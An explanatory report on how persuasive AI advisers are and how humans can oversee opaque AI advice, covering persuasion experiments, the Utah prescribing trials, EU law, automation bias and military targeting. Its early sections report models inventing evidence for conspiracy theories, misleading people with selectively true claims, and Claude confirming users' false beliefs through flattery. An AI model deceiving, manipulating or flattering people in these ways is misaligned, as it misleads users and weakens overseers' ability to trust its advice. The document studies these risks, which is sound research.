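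The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but now raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. It failed to support the theory in about one in seven of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64 per cent as effective as the standard version. It still misled people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context.

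Here the truth advantage came from the adviser, not its listeners. GPT-4o could usually tell which claims were true, and true claims tend to support true conclusions. Conspiracy theories are also among the most thoroughly documented falsehoods. Telling an adviser to be accurate would help much less if it were sincerely wrong. An adviser that recommended a bad fifty-year economic plan, for example, might believe all its figures, and the instruction would not change its advice.

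Models from different companies differed greatly in how readily they would mislead people. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 had permission to invent evidence, and each raised people's belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when arguing for it. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory or refused to argue, so belief fell by 14 points.

After people in the first experiment had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory ended up almost six points lower than before they had heard either copy. This is encouraging for debate between advisers, but in a real debate no researchers would announce beforehand which adviser had been lying.

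People were also more cautious about repeating a conspiracy theory than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The case against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while the case for a theory increased it by at most nine. The posts were only an exercise, but the difference may be a reason to ask people what they would say publicly before they act on an adviser's argument.

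### When the truth has an advantage

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closest to measuring how often advisers convince people of true answers and how often of false ones, the two rates that determine how strongly being convinced should count as evidence. In four experiments, people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When an AI adviser disagreed with someone and its past record gave no clue to whether it was right, it convinced them 81 per cent of the time if its answer was true and 71 per cent if it was false. Someone who thought the adviser's answer equally likely to be true or false, and was then convinced, should therefore be only about 53 per cent confident in it.

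The advantage was larger when people had been surer of their original answers. If they were 50 per cent confident, the adviser was only about one percentage point more likely to convince them when it was right than when it was wrong. If they were 90 per cent confident, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to talk out of their answers. This larger advantage is little help to people seeking advice, since they usually ask about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right, as 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

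Conversation also seems necessary for true answers to be more convincing than false ones. When the adviser only stated an answer, true answers were no more convincing than false ones. In a conversation, people can ask questions, and some false answers are hard to defend. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 gave up in 54 per cent of those conversations. Anyone can check the answer by working back one day from the end, which may have given the truth an advantage, and opaque advice is often not so easy to check.

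In the last experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant.

| Adviser | Convinced people of true answers | Convinced people of false answers | Confidence after being convinced, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 55% |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers, but being convinced by it was weaker evidence that the advice was right. This fits the suspicion some people have of persuasive advisers, though the experiment was too small to show that the truth advantage differed between people and GPT-5. The paper also points out that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but stronger advisers had a weaker truth advantage when they argued alone. Persuasive skill may therefore help judges who hear both sides but harm those who hear only one adviser.

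The human advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth partly because they were bad at lying. When they had to argue against their own first answer, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26 per cent if it was false. When they argued for their own first answer, the rates were 56 and 43 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who sincerely holds a mistaken view may be nearly as convincing as someone who is right. If the same is true of AI, making advisers honest will not be enough to make their arguments a reliable guide.

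### What feedback does

The same researchers' third experiment tested whether people learn which advisers to believe. GPT-4.5 discussed four questions with each person, arguing for either the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. In both cases, it then argued for a wrong answer to a fifth question, which the person had already answered correctly with about 95 per cent confidence.

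| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Gave up the right answer, without feedback | Gave up the right answer, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |
| Always right | 38% | 67% |

Without feedback, people were no better at resisting the adviser that had always been wrong, and the difference between 48 and 38 per cent could be chance. Feedback made them much warier of that adviser, but it also led two-thirds of the people with a good adviser to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

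Four right answers do not justify that much deference. An adviser who is right only 47 per cent of the time would still get all four right about one time in 20. The experiment shows how quickly people may defer after a few successes, which is what Barnes worried about with assistants that earn trust on easy questions.

People without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. On the first four questions they were less likely to accept false answers than true ones, but this did not make them warier of the adviser on the fifth. On moral questions and long-range strategy, people might likewise go on consulting a bad adviser, rejecting some of its claims without concluding that it is unreliable.

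People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start but were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Flattery by the adviser was one of the few tactics associated with successful persuasion, even when the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message. An experiment that assigned flattery at random would give stronger evidence.

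### Advisers that nobody told to persuade

In all of these conversation experiments, the researchers told the models which side to argue for, and in several they let the models lie. An ordinary adviser usually chooses its own answer, and nobody has told it to change the user's mind. Its errors may therefore be rarer and may persuade people differently.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team of Anthropic researchers and two academics, used AI models to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. Severe risk of distorting beliefs was rare, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000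 of them. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with what users already thought more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. For example, some users took technical glitches as proof that someone was spying on them, and Claude confirmed it. Such flattery can do harm by making people more certain of what they already believe. The persuasion experiments mostly don't measure this, because they test how far a model can move people towards a position it has been told to defend.

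In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, often with signs of regret. In one group of cases, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and later regretted it. People can regret a message once they see its effects, but someone who doesn't realize that a belief is false has no reason to complain about it.

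These ratings support the worry that training on approval rewards the wrong answers, but a further test was less alarming. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with a standard reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common this behaviour was.

The study cannot show whether Claude is more convincing when it is right, because the researchers did not record which of its answers were correct. The used-car and entrance-exam experiments give a rough estimate of this for ordinary advisers. People who read the model's explanations or full reasoning were about 1.2 and 1.4 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. For GPT-5, which was told to persuade, the figure was about 1.2. The questions and participants differed too much for a close comparison,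 but in each case being convinced was only weak evidence that the adviser was right.

It is less clear that the most persuasive advisers deserve the least trust. Models that researchers made more persuasive became less accurate, but when GPT-4o had to make only accurate claims, it argued for the truth about as well as before and for falsehoods much less well. An adviser can therefore be very persuasive without defending truth and falsehood equally well. To show that the most persuasive ordinary advisers deserve the least trust, we would need evidence that more persuasive advisers have a smaller truth advantage when they choose their own answers. Wen and colleagues' experiment had too many faults to provide that evidence.

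## Whether a person can oversee advice they cannot follow

People who can't follow an adviser's reasons can still control what happens to its advice. A bank that doesn't know why its trading program places an order can forbid orders above £1 million, have a second program look for strange orders, add up the gains and losses every evening, switch the trading program off, and make the supplier pay for errors.

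These controls have different weaknesses. A limit on scope works however the program reaches its decisions, but it also blocks good orders above £1 million. A check by a second program misses any mistake that both programs make. Counting gains and losses works for trading, but a hospital has nothing similar to count when it adopts a rule for allocating organs. Switching the program off helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time and the bank still employs people who can trade without it. Liability gives the supplier a reason to prevent errors, but any payment comes after the harm and can't exceed what the supplier and its insurer can pay.

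### Acne prescriptions in Utah

An app called Nolla Derm began a one-year trial in Utah in October 2026, prescribing acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026).

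Utah lets the app prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The app must turn away or pass to a human anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These limits cap the harm even if nobody understands how the app analyzes a face. The severity limit is weaker than the others if the app judges severity from its own scan, because one error could then lead to both the wrong treatment and a failure to involve a doctor.

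Doctors check the app's work less closely as the trial goes on. In stage 1, two physicians separately approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before a pharmacy receives it. In stage 2, for up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In stage 3, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports one physician in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3. However, the state's and the company's accounts both give two physicians in stage 1 and a monthly sample in stage 3.

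Stage 1 can stop a bad prescription before it does harm if the mistake is visible in the patient's answers or photographs. Two physicians won't catch an allergy the patient forgot to mention, because they see the same file as the app. They are also unlikely to see rare faults. A fault that affects one patient in 500 has only about an 18 per cent chance of appearing among the first 100 patients.

In stage 2, physicians can catch the same kinds of mistake, but by then the patient may have used the wrong cream for a week. That is tolerable with acne cream but would not be with insulin. The advantage of this stage is that physicians see more cases. If it reaches 500 patients, the fault that affects one in 500 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing, and repeated errors, such as mistaking another skin condition for acne, become easier to notice.

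The sampling in stage 3 is much more likely to catch faults that affect many people than isolated ones. Suppose a software update makes the app give 20 patients the wrong cream in one month. A 10 per cent sample has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewer recognises such an error only half the time, the chance of catching the fault falls to 64 per cent, and the chance of catching an error that affects a single patient is 5 per cent. A physician would learn of some of the missed cases through side effects, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may just stop using it.

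The company must report any severe side effect or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. The app then goes back to needing a physician's approval for every prescription. This power to stop is well designed because patients return to a working alternative instead of going without treatment. It only works if the company still has enough physicians to take over.

### What agreement with doctors can show

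To move to the next stage, the app needs at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious side effects, and written approval from the state. The company already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases.

Agreement with physicians is a reasonable test for acne, which dermatologists understand well, but it doesn't measure whether patients get better. Stage 1 can end after four weeks, while acne creams often take two or three months to show their full effect. Agreement may also be too high if the physicians see the app's choice before making their own.

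The test would be unsuitable for an adviser that knew more than doctors. Suppose that doctors choose the best treatment for 85 per cent of patients and a new system does so for 95 per cent. Both can be right for at most 85 per cent of patients and make the same mistake for at most 5 per cent, so they can agree on at most 90 per cent. The better system would therefore fail a test that requires 95 per cent agreement, while a system that copied the doctors' mistakes would pass. To approve the better system, the state would have to compare patients' results, as London proposes.

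Nobody has settled how accurate such systems must be either. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy is good enough for a system that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. An article from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls for common standards and argues that developers should measure risks such as flattery and unpredictable errors before release.

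A dispute over another Utah trial drew more public scrutiny to how the state supervises these systems. In that trial, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and recommended suspending the trial. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The trial continued, but in early November a clinician was still authorising every renewal.

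The state has since tightened the conditions for giving Doctronic more independence. The system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it must complete 250 in each group of medicines before that group can advance. This is an improvement, because 240 correct renewals of blood-pressure tablets are weak evidence that the system renews antidepressants correctly. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

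### Who answers for a mistake

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The company must also carry insurance or be able to cover claims itself, and a licensed physician's name appears on every prescription. The state can relax only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks whether the app is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

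Utah published a draft law on 24 November 2026 that would set permanent rules for such systems. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises it. For a review to count as meaningful, a licensed clinician must assess the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five arrangements that don't count:

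- reviewing some outputs and not others
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- treating a clinician's failure to object as approval
- relying on a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each output

Stages 2 and 3 of the acne trial would therefore not count as meaningful review, and the draft would allow them only under a temporary agreement with the state. The last item on the list matters most for opaque advice. A clinician can judge an acne prescription from the photographs. But if a system recommended a cancer treatment for reasons beyond current medical knowledge, no amount of time would give the clinician enough information, so on a strict reading nobody could meaningfully review it.

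The draft would also protect clinicians who act on wrong advice, unless they could reasonably have detected the error. Errors in opaque advice are hard to detect, so clinicians would be most protected when they least understand the advice. The protection would not cover hospitals or developers. When a system acts before any review, a patient could recover the full amount from anyone who controls it. This would put the cost on the organisations that can test the system, which seems better than blaming a doctor who could not have spotted the mistake.

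Doctors who overrule an AI take a different risk, because jurors may blame them more if the AI was right. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the case, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 per cent did. That fell to 48.8 per cent when people learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who expects a jury to reason this way has a motive to follow the AI even when their own judgement is better. Courts could reduce that motive by telling juries how often the AI is wrong.

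### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

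A company can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But Article 22 doesn't cover a doctor who considers an AI system's recommendation and then makes their own decision.

Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that this right entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description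 of every step. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling requires a faithful explanation, since it concerns the procedure that the company actually used, but not a complete one. A company can often produce the suggested kind of explanation even when its system is opaque, by changing one entry and running the system again. If raising the applicant's income by €200 a month turns the refusal into an approval, the applicant learns something useful, but not how income combines with everything else or whether the rule is fair.

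Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in credit, hiring and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. None of this requires them to follow the reasoning behind each answer.

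Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give the explanation, so a bank could owe one even if a clerk made the final decision.

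Most of these duties are not yet in force. The 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 still took effect on 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems, so people will probably have trouble using it before December 2027.

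### Supervisors who miss the errors

These laws assume that a person with the right training and authority will catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making it acceptable to use faulty algorithms and letting agencies and developers shift the blame to the human overseers.

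Experience helps people catch wrong advice, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 and 46 per cent of the time, respectively. These were specialists reading the kind of image they had trained on, so people supervising advice beyond their own knowledge would probably do worse.

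Supervisors can do better when they have information that the system lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong risk scores. The workers didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. This supports Lange's view that people should keep their own reasons in mind even when they normally defer.

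A supervisor who can overrule a good adviser can also add more errors than they remove. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 50 of 10,000 cases, and the supervisor catches half of these errors but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the right advice. That leaves 25 errors and adds 199, so wrong decisions rise from 50 to 224. If two such supervisors had to agree before overruling the system, and they made their mistakes independently, there would be about 42 wrong decisions. Whether one person should be able to overrule an adviser alone therefore depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are, which the organisation would have to measure.

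Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. They would have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that people can supervise it in the way proposed, and submit both to public review. Utah could collect such evidence by adding some prescriptions that dermatologists know to be wrong to the physicians' queue and counting how many the physicians catch. Airports test luggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays. This method works only when somebody already knows which advice is wrong, so it can't measure how well people supervise a system whose advice is beyond any expert's knowledge.

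### A thousand targets in a day

Supervisors who would otherwise do well can fail when they have to work too fast. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a system made by Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

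The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

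Palantir's reply and the press accounts could both be partly right. Software can work as designed and still present old information that makes a school look like a military building. A person who approved the strike using the same information would have made the same mistake, however carefully they looked. To catch it, they would have needed a recent photograph or someone who knew the area, and time to check.

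A strike every 86 seconds leaves little time to check each target unless many people share the work. If a team needs half an hour to check one target properly, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which would occupy 21 teams working around the clock for a day. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war began, so the rate of strikes alone doesn't show that anyone rushed. But we learn little from a commander's statement that a human approved every strike unless we also know how long that person had and what else they could consult. The AI Act would not have helped here because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

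### Rules against manipulation

Oversight is harder still if the adviser can influence the people who supervise it. Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025, a date the 2026 amendments did not change. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

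The ban can apply even if the company intended no harm, because it covers techniques that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour. It would still be hard to use against an adviser whose reasons nobody can follow, because a regulator would have to show that the adviser had deceived someone rather than made a mistake, and that the person would otherwise have chosen differently.

Developers set broader rules for their own models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their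 instructions don't cover. A 2025 version told models not to steer users towards the model's own agenda, whether through psychological pressure or by leaving out relevant facts.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It says Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it was trying to influence them, or would expect them to be upset on finding out. The constitution also says Claude should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people. Separately, it says Claude should not undermine humans' ability to oversee and correct AI.

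Like a legal ban, this test can miss sincere errors. Such documents also describe how a company wants its model to behave, and the model may behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the constitution, yet it increased people's belief in conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues gave it permission to invent evidence.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them, but they differ on whether to include manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's framework has concentrated on other dangers, such as biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion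 in its framework in April 2025, saying it would address the risk through the Model Spec and limits on political use. In July 2025 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. OpenAI signed the code, which commits it to assessing this risk in Europe even though it had removed it from its own framework.
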